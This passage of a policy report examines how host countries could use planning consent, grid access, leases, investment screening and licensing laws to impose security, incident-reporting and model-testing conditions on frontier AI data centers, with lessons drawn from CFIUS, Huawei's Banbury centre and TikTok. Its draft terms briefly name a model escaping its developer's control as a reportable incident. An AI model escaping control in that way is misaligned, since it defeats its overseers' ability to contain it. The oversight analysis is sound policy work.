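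The US government also has a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in it, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI data centers lack established standards, guidelines and best practices. The draft covers computers, networks and storage, and leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a parallel project. The parts of a site that a host state can influence most are among those left out, so a host that wanted to act now would have to write much of its own physical security standard.

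IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, and that some features can only be included at the outset. It expects many AI data centers to be built outside the West because of energy and permitting constraints, and thinks they will be especially vulnerable there. Siting approval is the right time to set security conditions because it comes before construction begins.

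### Which demands fit a building?

Of the three conditions, security suits hosted compute best because the operator controls the fences, guards and network connections, and can comply without knowing anything about a model's behavior. The protection also stays in place when one model replaces another. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act already calls for adequate cybersecurity for both the most capable models and their physical infrastructure, including servers.

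Incident reporting only partly works as a hosting condition. A break-in or a strange burst of outgoing data leaves evidence at the site. But if a model running in Norway helps a user in Brazil plan an attack, the harm happens in Brazil, and the developer is the company most likely to trace it to the model. Strong security can make reporting harder still, because an operator that can't see inside its customer's computers can't report what goes wrong there. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while the chips process it, so that even the operator can't read it. RAND includes it from SL4 upward.

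Of the three conditions, testing has the weakest connection to the hosting site. A model trained in Texas can do the same things in Norway, so testers learn nothing extra by testing it at a Norwegian site, and the site's operator usually has no right to give them access to it. The connection is stronger if the developer trains the model at the site, because the checkpoints are then on the host's territory.

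This order is unfortunate for a host that worries mainly about what a model can do, because a building permit provides the least support for the condition that would reveal the most about the model's capabilities.

### A draft for a 500 MW site

Suppose a host is about to approve a 500 MW site, with about 40 percent of the power draw of Colossus 2. It is big enough that the host should allow for frontier training as well as inference. A hyperscaler will build and run the site, and a frontier developer will rent all of it. The host might attach these terms, which are an illustration and not any government's proposal:

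1. Security. Before the first chips arrive, the operator must show an independent assessor that the site can stop criminal groups and malicious insiders, using a list of measures drawn from RAND's SL3. The design must leave room for SL4, including a separate area for storing weights and space for hardware that limits outgoing data. The assessor returns every year.
2. Incident reporting. The operator and the tenant must each tell the host's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone has broken into the site or tampered with its equipment, that someone has accessed or copied weights there without permission, or that a model running there has escaped its developer's control. Nobody need have been hurt. The limit is 24 hours if lives are at risk. The agency keeps reports confidential.
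3. Testing. Before the tenant runs a new frontier model at the site, for customers or its own staff, the host's AI safety institute gets 20 business days to test it. The tenant supplies a version without safeguards and allows fine-tuning through an interface, but keeps the weights. The institute can extend the period once, by ten days. If it finds a severe risk, the model stays off the site until the developer has dealt with it.
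4. Pass-through. The operator may not let anyone run a frontier model at the site until the model's developer has accepted the reporting and testing terms in a contract. The contract must let the host enforce those terms directly, and must require the same terms in any sublease.

"Frontier model" also needs a definition. New York uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10^25, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models may exceed that threshold within a few years. A small testing institute would probably prefer New York's higher threshold.

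An ordinary pass-through clause might not be enough. If the developer refused a test, the host could penalize the hyperscaler, which could then act against the developer under their contract. But the developer would be its only customer at the site, so the hyperscaler might prefer to pay a fine. The draft therefore gives the host a direct claim against the developer. The contract would also need an exception to its confidentiality terms, or the operator might break its lease by filing a report. King & Spalding suggests similar exceptions to companies preparing for a separate Warner bill on data centers' energy and water use, and advises them to specify in their contracts who reports what.

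Even in a perfect contract, the testing term could delay the use of the host's data center but not the model's release. The developer could release the model from Texas on the first day, serve the host's citizens from there, and move it to the new site after the institute had finished testing.

If the developer left after two years and another company moved in, much as Microsoft took OpenAI's expected place at Narvik, the security term would mostly survive because the operator and the building would still be there. The assessor would have to check how the new tenant stores and uses its weights, and the operator would still have to report break-ins. Without the pass-through clause, however, the developer's reporting duty and the whole testing term would end when the first tenant left, and the institute would hold test results for a model that no longer ran in the country.

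A clause that covered only tenants would also fail if the new tenant were a cloud company selling access to another developer's model, because that developer might never sign a lease at the site. The draft therefore applies whenever someone runs a frontier model there, whoever rents the space. New York's RAISE Act similarly covers models that operate even partly in the state. It requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner. A host could require a new filing whenever a different developer's model starts running at the site.

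The operator would still press the host to drop the testing term if the only company willing to rent the site rejected it, because the operator would be left with an expensive empty building. The contract would also need to make the reporting duty outlast the lease, because companies sometimes discover a theft long after it happened. Otherwise, a developer that learned a year after leaving that someone had copied its weights at the site would not have to tell the host.

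## Which legal powers could carry such conditions?

The draft terms for a 500 MW site would become binding only once an official with the legal power to impose them did so. Most of the powers a host has today exist to manage land, electricity or foreign ownership, and a court may strike down a condition that uses one of them for something else. A developer usually deals with planning officials first, then the grid company, then anyone offering public land or tax relief, then investment screeners, and finally the regulators of running sites. England is a good place to examine the powers that apply early in a project because its courts have explained in some detail what a planning condition can do.

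### Planning consent

In England the local council normally decides whether a data center can go ahead, and it can attach conditions to its permission. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set the limits in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). A company had permission to store synthetic rubber in old aircraft hangars, on condition that it removed the hangars when the permission ran out. The judges held the condition invalid because demolishing the buildings had nothing to do with changing what went on inside them. Under what lawyers now call the Newbury tests, a condition must:

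1. serve a planning purpose, and not some other purpose, however desirable;
2. fairly and reasonably relate to the development that the council is permitting;
3. not be so unreasonable that no reasonable planning authority could have imposed it.

If a council made the draft's testing term a planning condition, nobody could run a new frontier model at the site until officials had tested it.

A planning purpose has to concern the use of land. By setting AI safety conditions, the council would be regulating a product instead, and a court would probably say so. The council could argue that running AI models is how the company will use the land, and that planners already deal with dangerous uses, such as storing explosives. But the danger an explosives store poses to its neighbors depends on its location, while a model that helps someone build a weapon is just as dangerous to them wherever it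 runs.

The condition has a similar problem with the second test, because the building doesn't create the risk and refusing permission wouldn't remove it. The council's case would be slightly stronger if the developer planned to train models at the site, because the development would then produce the models to be tested.

The condition might pass the third test. English councils often forbid the use of a building until something else has happened, even if that depends on another party, so a ban on running untested models isn't absurd in form. But it would be very hard to enforce, because a planning officer can't tell which model a server is running. A condition is invalid if it fails any one of the tests, and this one probably fails two.

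A developer could not make the condition lawful by volunteering for it either. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court considered a wind turbine developer's promise to give 4 percent of the turbine's turnover to a local community fund. The court held that the council should not have taken the promise into account, because the money had no real connection with the use of the land. An offer of model testing would face the same objection. This may be one reason the Data Centre Covenant ties its Local Benefit Plan to government help rather than to planning permission. In the Covenant, HM Treasury explains that developers must already fund local infrastructure through the planning system, and that strategic sites will have to go further.

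Some security requirements are easier to justify as planning conditions. Crime prevention is an ordinary planning concern, so a council can ask for fences, cameras and controlled gates. A hardware limit on outgoing data and a duty to report the theft of model weights to a cybersecurity agency are much less closely related to land use.

Planning permission has one advantage over a contract. It runs with the land, so a valid condition binds later owners and occupiers without a pass-through clause. But the council has to set the condition when it grants permission. After that, it can modify the permission only until the building is finished, and it usually has to pay compensation. Narvik's planners approved the zoning in 2021, so they would have had to foresee frontier AI to write such a condition.

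English councils also have less freedom to refuse data centers than they used to. Clark and colleagues report that councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centers. A council that turned down a site because the developer rejected model testing would probably lose the appeal.

### The national planning route

Since January 8, 2026, a developer in England has been able to ask for a national minister, instead of the local council, to decide whether to approve a data centre. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, the developer requests a direction that brings the project into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, which also handles major roads and power stations. The minister can agree only if the project is nationally significant.

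The minister has somewhat more freedom than a council and could probably justify a stricter security requirement. Until a national policy statement is final, the minister decides data center cases under section 105 of the Planning Act 2008, according to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025). That section lets the minister consider any matter they think both important and relevant, which could well include national security. The policy statement will eventually set the criteria for these decisions, and ministers must generally follow it.

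The act allows requirements "in connection with the development", and government guidance applies tests much like those for ordinary planning conditions, so a testing requirement would still need a link to the building. The government has published a draft of the policy statement and could use the final version to say that protecting model weights is relevant to the decision. That would help more with security requirements than with testing requirements, because a policy statement can't widen the act.

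The route is also optional. If ministers made it more demanding than the local one, a developer could apply to the council instead. The government would need to offer enough speed or certainty to make the extra conditions worthwhile.

### Priority for a grid connection

Britain's network companies generally have to offer a connection to anyone who asks and will pay. They can't refuse a site because of the models it will run. The government can, however, change who gets connected first.

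The energy regulator has already proposed attaching conditions to a place in the queue. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation published in July, proposes a commitment fee for data centers and milestones that they must reach to keep their place. These proposals show that the queue can carry conditions, although their purpose is to remove speculative projects.

The government decides which projects deserve priority for grid connections. Its energy department, DESNZ, consulted on this in March in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026). The department notes that its proposals apply across Great Britain and don't need the consent of the Scottish or Welsh governments. Those governments run their own planning systems, so ministers in London have wider reach through the grid than through planning law.

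Under the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, the government and Ofgem can also push through changes to industry rules and connection arrangements until December 2028, according to the law firm CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). Parliament granted these powers to fix the connection process, and ministers would have trouble showing that requiring a model evaluation serves that purpose.

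It would be legally safer for ministers to put the safety terms into the definition of a "strategic" data center. The government says it wants these sites in the national interest. HM Treasury estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030, partly to have "secure access to AI models locally". A minister could reasonably say that a site contributes more to that aim if British officials have tested the models it runs. According to Clark and colleagues, "exceptionally strategic" sites will have the further benefit of being able to use their own generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection.

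A priority scheme binds the company that applies for the grid connection, which may be a builder with no frontier model, so the government would need a clause requiring that company to pass the conditions on to the AI developers using the site. The government's bargaining power also drops sharply once the site is connected, because the site no longer needs a place in the queue. A testing duty meant to last for the life of the site would therefore have to be in a separate agreement signed before connection.

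### Public land and tax incentives

A government that owns the land can negotiate lease conditions that it couldn't impose as a planning authority, because the company agrees to them. Public bodies must still act within their own powers. The UK has this opportunity at its first AI Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, which is on a campus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body.

The closest precedent for the draft terms is from the United States. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the defense and energy departments to offer federal land for AI data centers. The order called for security standards that covered model weights, and for developers to work with the government on evaluating their models' national security risks. President Trump revoked it six months later. The order shows that officials could fit security and model evaluation into a land deal, but it did not test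 whether companies would accept such terms from a foreign landlord.

A lease can last for decades, and in England a company that takes it over inherits most of its terms. A developer that only rents a hyperscaler's servers is harder to reach. It has no lease and probably doesn't count as an occupier of the land, so the lease would need the draft's pass-through term to reach it. Demanding AI terms would also lower the price a lease fetches, which is a problem for councils because they normally have to get the best price for their land.

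Tax incentives work similarly but are also available on private land. American states have long tied sales tax exemptions for data centers to minimum investment and jobs. Virginia's exemption has covered equipment bought by tenants as well as by the operator. Covering tenants' equipment is useful for a safety condition because servers make up most of a site's cost. A host that exempts the servers from tax has a direct relationship with their owner, who is sometimes the developer.

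The weakness of financial incentives is that a company can turn them down. Clark and colleagues put the cost of one planned campus, at Blyth in Northumberland, at £10 billion. A Growth Zone might save a large site £80 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of that. A developer might accept incident reporting in return for the saving, but it would be less likely to let a foreign government fine-tune an unreleased model. Incentives do give the government leverage for longer than grid priority does, provided it pays them every year and can stop.

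### Investment screening

Many governments review foreign investments for threats to national security and can approve them with conditions. These conditions can go well beyond land use to cover access, staffing, data and technology. But most screening laws apply when someone acquires a company or an asset, so they may not cover data centers, which are often built from scratch on undeveloped land.

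*算力即控制权* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai based on interviews with lawyers at Freshfields, gives the Dutch and German thresholds in the table and describes the British and Japanese reforms.

| Host | What brings a data center into screening | Size threshold | Does it cover a new building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Buying control of an operator that serves certain public bodies; government plans to add all third-party operators | None at present | Only if ministers call in the purchase or lease of the land |
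| Netherlands | Acquiring 30 percent or more of the votes | 50 MW | Not by itself |
| Germany | A non-EU investor acquiring 10 percent or more of the votes | 3.5 MW | Not by itself |
| Japan | Foreign investment in a listed sector | None | Sometimes, because opening a branch or business office can count |
| Australia | Starting a "national security business" or buying a stake in one | None | Yes, if the site qualifies, for example by holding certain government data |

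Germany's megawatt threshold, which comes from its rules on critical infrastructure, is less than a tenth of the Dutch one, but a 500 MW site is far above both. Neither threshold would apply if an American hyperscaler built the site through a subsidiary it already owned, because there would be no acquisition.

Under the United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can call in acquisitions of assets, including land, as well as companies. They could therefore review a foreign hyperscaler's purchase of land for a data centre. They can call in a deal up to five years after it takes place, but must do so within six months of learning about it. They can impose conditions only if these are necessary and proportionate to deal with a national security risk.

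Australia comes closest to screening new sites directly. A foreign investor needs approval to start a national security business, whatever its value, and the Treasurer can attach conditions to that approval. In limited circumstances the Treasurer can also impose new conditions later, which is unusual among the powers that apply before a site opens. But whether a site counts as a national security business depends largely on whose data it handles, so one that only trained an American company's models might not qualify.

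In May 2026, Japan's parliament amended the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to apply stricter review to indirect acquisitions and sectors sensitive for cybersecurity. 高 reports that Japan also plans a review body drawn from several ministries, modeled on the US committee that screens foreign investment. This body could bring AI specialists into a decision, although the reform doesn't require it to examine AI models.

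The Freshfields lawyers disagree slightly about new buildings in Europe. Ge Wenting warns that, given the attention to AI, building a new site is no longer a reliably safe way to get through investment screening. Laurent Bougard says that, outside sensitive sectors, investors who add capacity are often received more favorably than those who buy existing sites. Both can be right, since a frontier data center adds capacity in a sector that is becoming more sensitive.

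The Netherlands relies on planning to control new sites. Since 2022 it has barred most new hyperscale data centers of 70 MW or more. A government that can ban a type of building could also grant conditional exceptions, but Dutch planners would face limits much like those in England if the conditions concerned AI models.

Screeners get another chance to review a site if its ownership changes after it opens. Narvik's ownership changed twice in 2026, and each change could have prompted a review in a country with suitable rules. A change of tenant matters most for model testing, but Microsoft replacing OpenAI would probably not have prompted a review, because renting capacity is not normally an acquisition.

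Foreign investment screening suits security conditions best, because its purpose is to stop a foreign owner from exposing something sensitive. A testing condition is harder to justify, because the host would have to argue that foreign control of the site makes an untested model more dangerous, even though the developer could offer the same model from abroad. A law that screens only foreign investors also would not apply if a domestic company built the site for a foreign tenant.

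### Singapore's operating licenses

An operating license avoids many of these problems because the company must hold it for as long as the site runs. The clearest example is Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on October 7, 2026.

Singapore has little land and limited power, so it had strong reasons to ration data centers even before this law. It paused new projects in 2019 and then awarded capacity through two limited tenders, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*. The country now has more than 1.6 GW across about 70 sites, not much more than the computers alone draw at Colossus 2.

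The law creates two licenses, both issued by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the ministry responsible for digital development, sets out who needs them:

- The security and resilience license applies to data centers with at least 10 MW of computing equipment that serve outside customers. It also applies to cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years.
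- The sustainability license applies to every data center with at least 3 MW of computing equipment. Operators will have to meet energy efficiency standards, with rules on water and computer equipment possible later.

A large site that serves outside customers needs both. About two-thirds of Singapore's data centers are over the thresholds for the security license, according to Lee's Straits Times article *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (2026).

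Holders of the security license must protect their sites physically and against cyberattacks, plan for disasters, and tell IMDA about certain cyber incidents and disruptions. IMDA can fine a company that fails to meet the security and continuity requirements up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. IMDA can also suspend or revoke a license, or change its conditions after issuing it.

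IMDA's power to change conditions would matter a great deal for frontier AI. IMDA could begin with ordinary security rules and add protection for model weights if a site started to hold valuable ones, whereas a planning officer has to guess what a site will need for decades. Most of the detailed requirements don't exist yet. According to a report republished by Singapore Law Watch, companies will need their licenses by mid-2027, and the government will finalize the requirements from 2027 onward.

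The law has gaps that limit its use for this purpose. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) explains that the security requirements for a data center cover only what its operator directly controls, which excludes customers' own equipment in rented space if the operator doesn't control it. If a frontier developer put its own servers in a rented hall, the operator would have to guard the hall, but the license would not govern how the developer protected the model weights on those servers. Cloud data centers, where the licensed company usually owns the servers, will have a separate code of practice.

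A data center that a company uses only internally doesn't need the security license, so a developer could build one only for training and need just the sustainability license. The cloud license has a similar gap. It covers companies that rent out computing power or platforms for building software, but not those that sell finished software, so a company that sold only a chatbot would probably be exempt. Singapore drew these lines because it was worried about outages that would stop people from banking or shopping. A failed training run would not cause such an outage, and a stolen model could do great harm without interrupting any service in Singapore.

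The most promising part of the law for AI safety deals with economic commitments. Companies competing for new capacity promise things like investment, jobs and research. IMDA can now make those promises license conditions, and will work with the Economic Development Board when a company seems to have broken one. MDDI describes the enforceable promises as "strategic, economic, and green energy commitments".

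"Strategic" might be broad enough to include safety testing, though that reading is untested and a company could challenge it. In its next tender, Singapore could give extra credit to bidders whose tenants would let officials test frontier models, then write that promise into the winner's license. No other power discussed here combines competition for a scarce site, a company's own consent and a continuing license. Singapore doesn't generally apply these commitments to existing sites, so the approach would work only for new capacity. In the August 2026 tender, four operators shared 200 MW, an average of 50 MW each, which is too little for frontier training by current standards.

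All the members of parliament supported the law in the end, but some worried that even the ordinary requirements would send investment to Singapore's neighbors. Tan Kiat How, the minister leading the debate, replied that Singapore was "not seeking to attract every megawatt". A host still looking for its first large site probably can't be as selective as a government with more demand than land.

### The UK's cyber bill

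The United Kingdom is moving toward ongoing regulation of data centers through cybersecurity law. Clause 4 of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centers an essential service, as power and water supply already are. As introduced, the bill covered sites with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. The UK has therefore been more willing than Singapore to cover a developer's private training site.

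Operators would have to register with the communications regulator, Ofcom, and take proportionate security measures. Ofcom would share responsibility with the science and technology department, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment*. The bill would also let ministers direct regulated companies to take particular steps when national security requires it.

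The reporting rules are close to those in the draft for a 500 MW site. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a first notice within 24 hours of the company learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Data center operators would also have to tell customers who had probably been harmed. A frontier developer that rented a site would therefore hear about a break-in that had probably harmed it, even if its contract didn't require notice.

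An incident could be reportable even if it interrupted no service, which would cover some of the thefts that New York's law misses. But the duty falls on the operator and concerns the systems behind its service. If a thief took model weights from a tenant's server without touching the operator's network, the operator might have nothing to report.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports a more specific measure from October 2026, an amendment meant to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Further regulations and consultation with industry will follow. Depending on how ministers write them, the regulations could bring AI developers into incident reporting for the first time in Britain. They would still be about cybersecurity, so they would not cover a model that gave a user dangerous biological advice.

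In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom bring smaller data centers into scope if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), uses much the same measure of importance as Singapore's law. It would cover a small site that the health service depended on, but not necessarily one that held a dangerous model's weights.

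As of December 5, the bill was not yet law, and the Lords were due to consider it again on December 7. In *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expects the duties to begin through later regulations, alongside new codes of practice, which would give data centers time to prepare after the bill passes.

### Matching powers to demands

The table gives a judgment of how well each power could carry the three demands, assuming the host acts before the site opens and isn't blocked by trade or investment treaties.

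| Power | Security standards | Incident reporting | Safety testing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local planning consent | Fences and access only | Poor | Probably unlawful in England |
| National planning consent | Fair | Poor | Doubtful |
| Grid priority | Good, with a separate agreement | Good, with a separate agreement | Possible as a test of "strategic" status |
| Public land lease | Good | Good | Good, if the leaseholder binds its customers |
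| Tax incentive | Fair | Fair | Possible, but easy to decline |
| Investment screening | Good, if there is a deal to review | Good, if there is a deal to review | Doubtful |
| Operating license or cyber law | Best | Best for break-ins and theft | Needs new law, except perhaps in Singapore |

A host that already has a licensing or cybersecurity law needs little or no new legislation to impose security conditions. Singapore could put many of the SL3 measures into its codes of practice, and Britain could do much the same once its bill is in force. Both would have to decide who is responsible for servers a tenant owns, and Singapore would probably have to amend its law to cover private training sites.

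Incident reporting needs more legal work. Existing cyber laws can cover a break-in at the site, and with careful drafting they could cover the theft of model weights. A model escaping its developer's control may not count as a cyber incident, and the operator may never notice it. The host would need to define loss of control in law and require the developer, as well as the operator, to report it.

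Access to models for testing is the condition that hosts most clearly lack the legal power to impose. They can offer land, electricity or money in exchange for it, and a company in a hurry may agree. To require testing from every developer, including those that don't need what it offers, a host will have to legislate. The simplest law would require whoever runs a frontier model on a large computing site in the country to hold a license. The law would have to state that its purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI, so that a court could not reject a testing condition as irrelevant to the building. It would also have to let the regulator change conditions as models change, and give existing sites time to apply.

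Such a license would cover a new tenant as soon as it loaded a frontier model, even if nobody had bought or altered the building or asked for more power. It would also be a law about AI models that applies based on where they run, and legislators might reasonably ask why it should exempt the same model when a company serves it to their citizens from Texas.

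## What do security agreements and vendor inspections teach?

A host that passed a licensing law for frontier models would still have to check that companies obeyed it. Governments have decades of experience checking foreign companies' promises, mostly because they feared spying. They have done fairly well at controlling who can enter a building or log in to a system, and much less well at determining what complex software will do. Inspectors' findings were rarely the main reason a government let a company stay or made it leave.

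### How a US mitigation agreement works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. If a deal poses a risk that looks manageable, CFIUS can clear it with a mitigation agreement, which binds the companies to security measures. A data center can come under review because of who invests in it or where it is. According to *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, foreign investment in a site may also be reviewable if the site has a role at a landing point for subsea cables.

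Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American data center operator that serves government contractors. Based on the annual report that CFIUS sent to Congress for 2025, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Risk finding. CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal and can take up to 45 more to investigate. It can seek security measures only if its analysis of the risk justifies them. Here it might worry that the buyer's home government could get at customers' data.
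2. Negotiation. CFIUS proposes measures, and the companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again to gain time. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. In seven cases they gave up the deal because CFIUS couldn't find measures that would resolve the risk, or because they rejected the ones it proposed.
3. Terms. The buyer might agree to keep certain equipment in the United States, separate the operator's network from its own, and let only authorized people into sensitive systems. It might also have to notify the government before moving stored data, and wait for officials to confirm that they don't object.
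4. Security officer. The operator appoints someone the government has approved. This person works inside the company, applies the terms from day to day and stays in regular contact with officials.
5. Third-party monitor. An outside firm, which the company normally pays, watches compliance and reports to the government. The agreement can require the monitor to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.
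6. Audits and visits. The company reports regularly, and must also report suspected violations. Independent auditors check its records. Officials can visit to interview staff, inspect systems and test the controls on doors and logins.
7. Penalties. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks the terms. After a material violation it can also reopen the deal, which could end with the president ordering a sale.

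The threat to reopen the deal probably worries companies more than the fines do. A host that only granted planning consent could not make a comparable threat.

### What CFIUS has found and punished

At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this was down from 242 a year earlier and that site visits fell from 79 to 40. At that pace, officials would need almost six years to visit every company once. Security officers, monitors and auditors paid by the companies therefore do most of the checking.

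The visits uncovered problems, though CFIUS doesn't say how many. It acknowledges that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty" and says it works with companies to fix them. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, concludes that CFIUS apparently imposed no penalties in 2025. Pillsbury more cautiously says only that CFIUS disclosed none, which doesn't prove there were none.

The best-known fine went to T-Mobile, the American phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed a security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with its rival Sprint. In 2020 and 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents. CFIUS announced in 2024 that it had fined the company $60 million. The fine was the largest in CFIUS's history at the time, but it was less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue, and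 T-Mobile kept Sprint.

The same year, the Treasury raised the basic maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, and the limit can be higher if the deal is worth more. The more useful lesson for a host is that it needs some way to learn of a break-in without help from the company it hosts, because T-Mobile broke its reporting duty as well as its security duty.

CFIUS doesn't publish what a typical agreement costs a company. The cost is high enough that the Trump administration, in its February 2025 investment policy, called for replacing "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations" with actions that companies can finish by a set date. CFIUS has been using mitigation agreements less. It cleared about 14 percent of notices with mitigation in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, then 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) points out that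 the fall began before the new policy, so the policy can't fully explain it.

One-off actions would suit some AI conditions, such as installing hardware that limits outgoing data, but not model testing, because a developer may put several new models on a site every year. A host that wants testing has to accept the kind of open-ended supervision that the US government is trying to move away from.

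CFIUS also turns down some deals rather than sign an agreement it can't supervise. DLA Piper (2026) warns investors that some concerns may be "too difficult to monitor" for an agreement to settle. A host could likewise leave out of its own draft any term it can't check.

### Team Telecom and subsea cables

A company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to land a subsea cable in the United States. Team Telecom, a committee led by the Justice Department, advises the FCC on applications with foreign involvement and can recommend approving them with conditions. Unlike CFIUS, it doesn't appear to publish yearly counts of agreements or breaches, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

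Two American companies, Google and Facebook, accepted security terms for an undersea cable they had already largely built. The Pacific Light Cable Network, which they backed, was to run from Los Angeles to Hong Kong. In June 2020, with much of the cable on the seabed, Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection because the Chinese government might gain access to the traffic. The companies reapplied to use only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. In December 2021 they signed agreements that required them to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to stop traffic on their parts of the cable within 24 hours. The FCC then approved the license.

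The review left the companies with an unused section to Hong Kong, a far greater burden than paperwork. They accepted this because a cable from Asia to California is worth little if it can't land in California. A data center host has less leverage, since a developer can serve most of the world from somewhere else.

Team Telecom can't fine anyone, but the FCC can fine a company or revoke its license. China Telecom's American subsidiary made five written commitments to the government in 2007. Fourteen years later, in 2021, the FCC revoked the subsidiary's authority to provide phone services in the United States, partly because it found that the company had broken two of them. The FCC also relied on the risk that the Chinese state could control the company, which compliance would not have removed.

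### Huawei's code in Banbury

The British government tried a more ambitious form of inspection. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had been selling to British networks since the mid-2000s, and the government wanted to know whether its products were safe. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, or HCSEC, where engineers could study its source code and equipment. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the center as a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary.

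Huawei paid for the center and employed its few dozen staff, who needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires for regular access to top-secret material. In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then set up an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. GCHQ took the lead in choosing senior staff for the center, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

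The board reported every year to the prime minister's national security adviser, and its conclusions got worse:

- 2015 to 2017. The board was satisfied each year that the center's work had sufficiently reduced the risks.
- 2018. It would now give only limited assurance, because the center had found weaknesses in how Huawei built its software.
- 2019. It found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to the law firm Skadden (2019), but didn't blame the Chinese state for them. Li and Soo, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the flaws already identified.
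- 2020. It described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. Converge Digest quotes its statement that it had seen nothing yet to give it confidence in Huawei's program of repairs.
- 2021. Huawei had made progress on several specific problems, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) found, but the center's work still indicated "no overall improvement" in software quality during 2020.

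For years the inspectors also had trouble with the more basic task of confirming that the code they read in Banbury was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the ones and zeros that the equipment runs. Inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary from the network, and if the two match exactly, they have read the right code.

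Huawei's binaries usually didn't match. A compiler can produce a different binary from the same source code if the date, the folder names or the compiler's version changes, and Huawei's build process was complicated and hard to reproduce. A mismatch therefore didn't prove tampering, but a malicious change could have hidden among thousands of harmless differences. Capacity Media reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted all products to have "repeatable builds", meaning that anyone who followed the same steps would get the same binary.

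Software from other companies made this harder. In one mobile base station product, the inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Some versions were old and had publicly known flaws. Fixing one of those flaws would have meant finding every affected copy.

Some findings led to repairs. Network operators took emergency measures against the flaw of national significance, and Huawei announced a $2 billion program to improve its engineering over five years. But the findings didn't settle whether Huawei could stay in the networks. In January 2020, after two years of critical reports, the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and limit its share of the rest. That July, it ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had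 cut the company off from the chips it used. The National Cyber Security Centre didn't think it could manage the security of equipment built with substitute parts.

Although Huawei paid the center's engineers, they produced some of the most damaging public evidence about its products. Their security clearances and a board under an intelligence official were probably a large part of the reason. The engineers also had years to study one company, so they could tell a flaw that Huawei had failed to fix from one it hadn't known about.

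### TikTok's arrangement with Oracle

TikTok offered the United States an even larger system of inspection but failed to persuade the government. CFIUS began examining TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, in 2019 out of concern that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or quietly influence which videos they saw. By 2022 TikTok had a detailed proposal, Project Texas, under which the American software company Oracle would store American users' data. TikTok would also set up an independent board and let officials examine its code, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle would compile the app from the code it had checked, which would avoid the matching problem that Britain had with Huawei.

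TikTok put the plan's cost at about $1.5 billion, and later told a court that it had spent over $2 billion. The government still rejected the plan. Its lawyers told the court that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review. TikTok updates its software constantly, so the reviewed code would be out of date by the time Oracle finished. Officials also said they lacked the resources to monitor compliance and didn't trust ByteDance enough to do without close monitoring.

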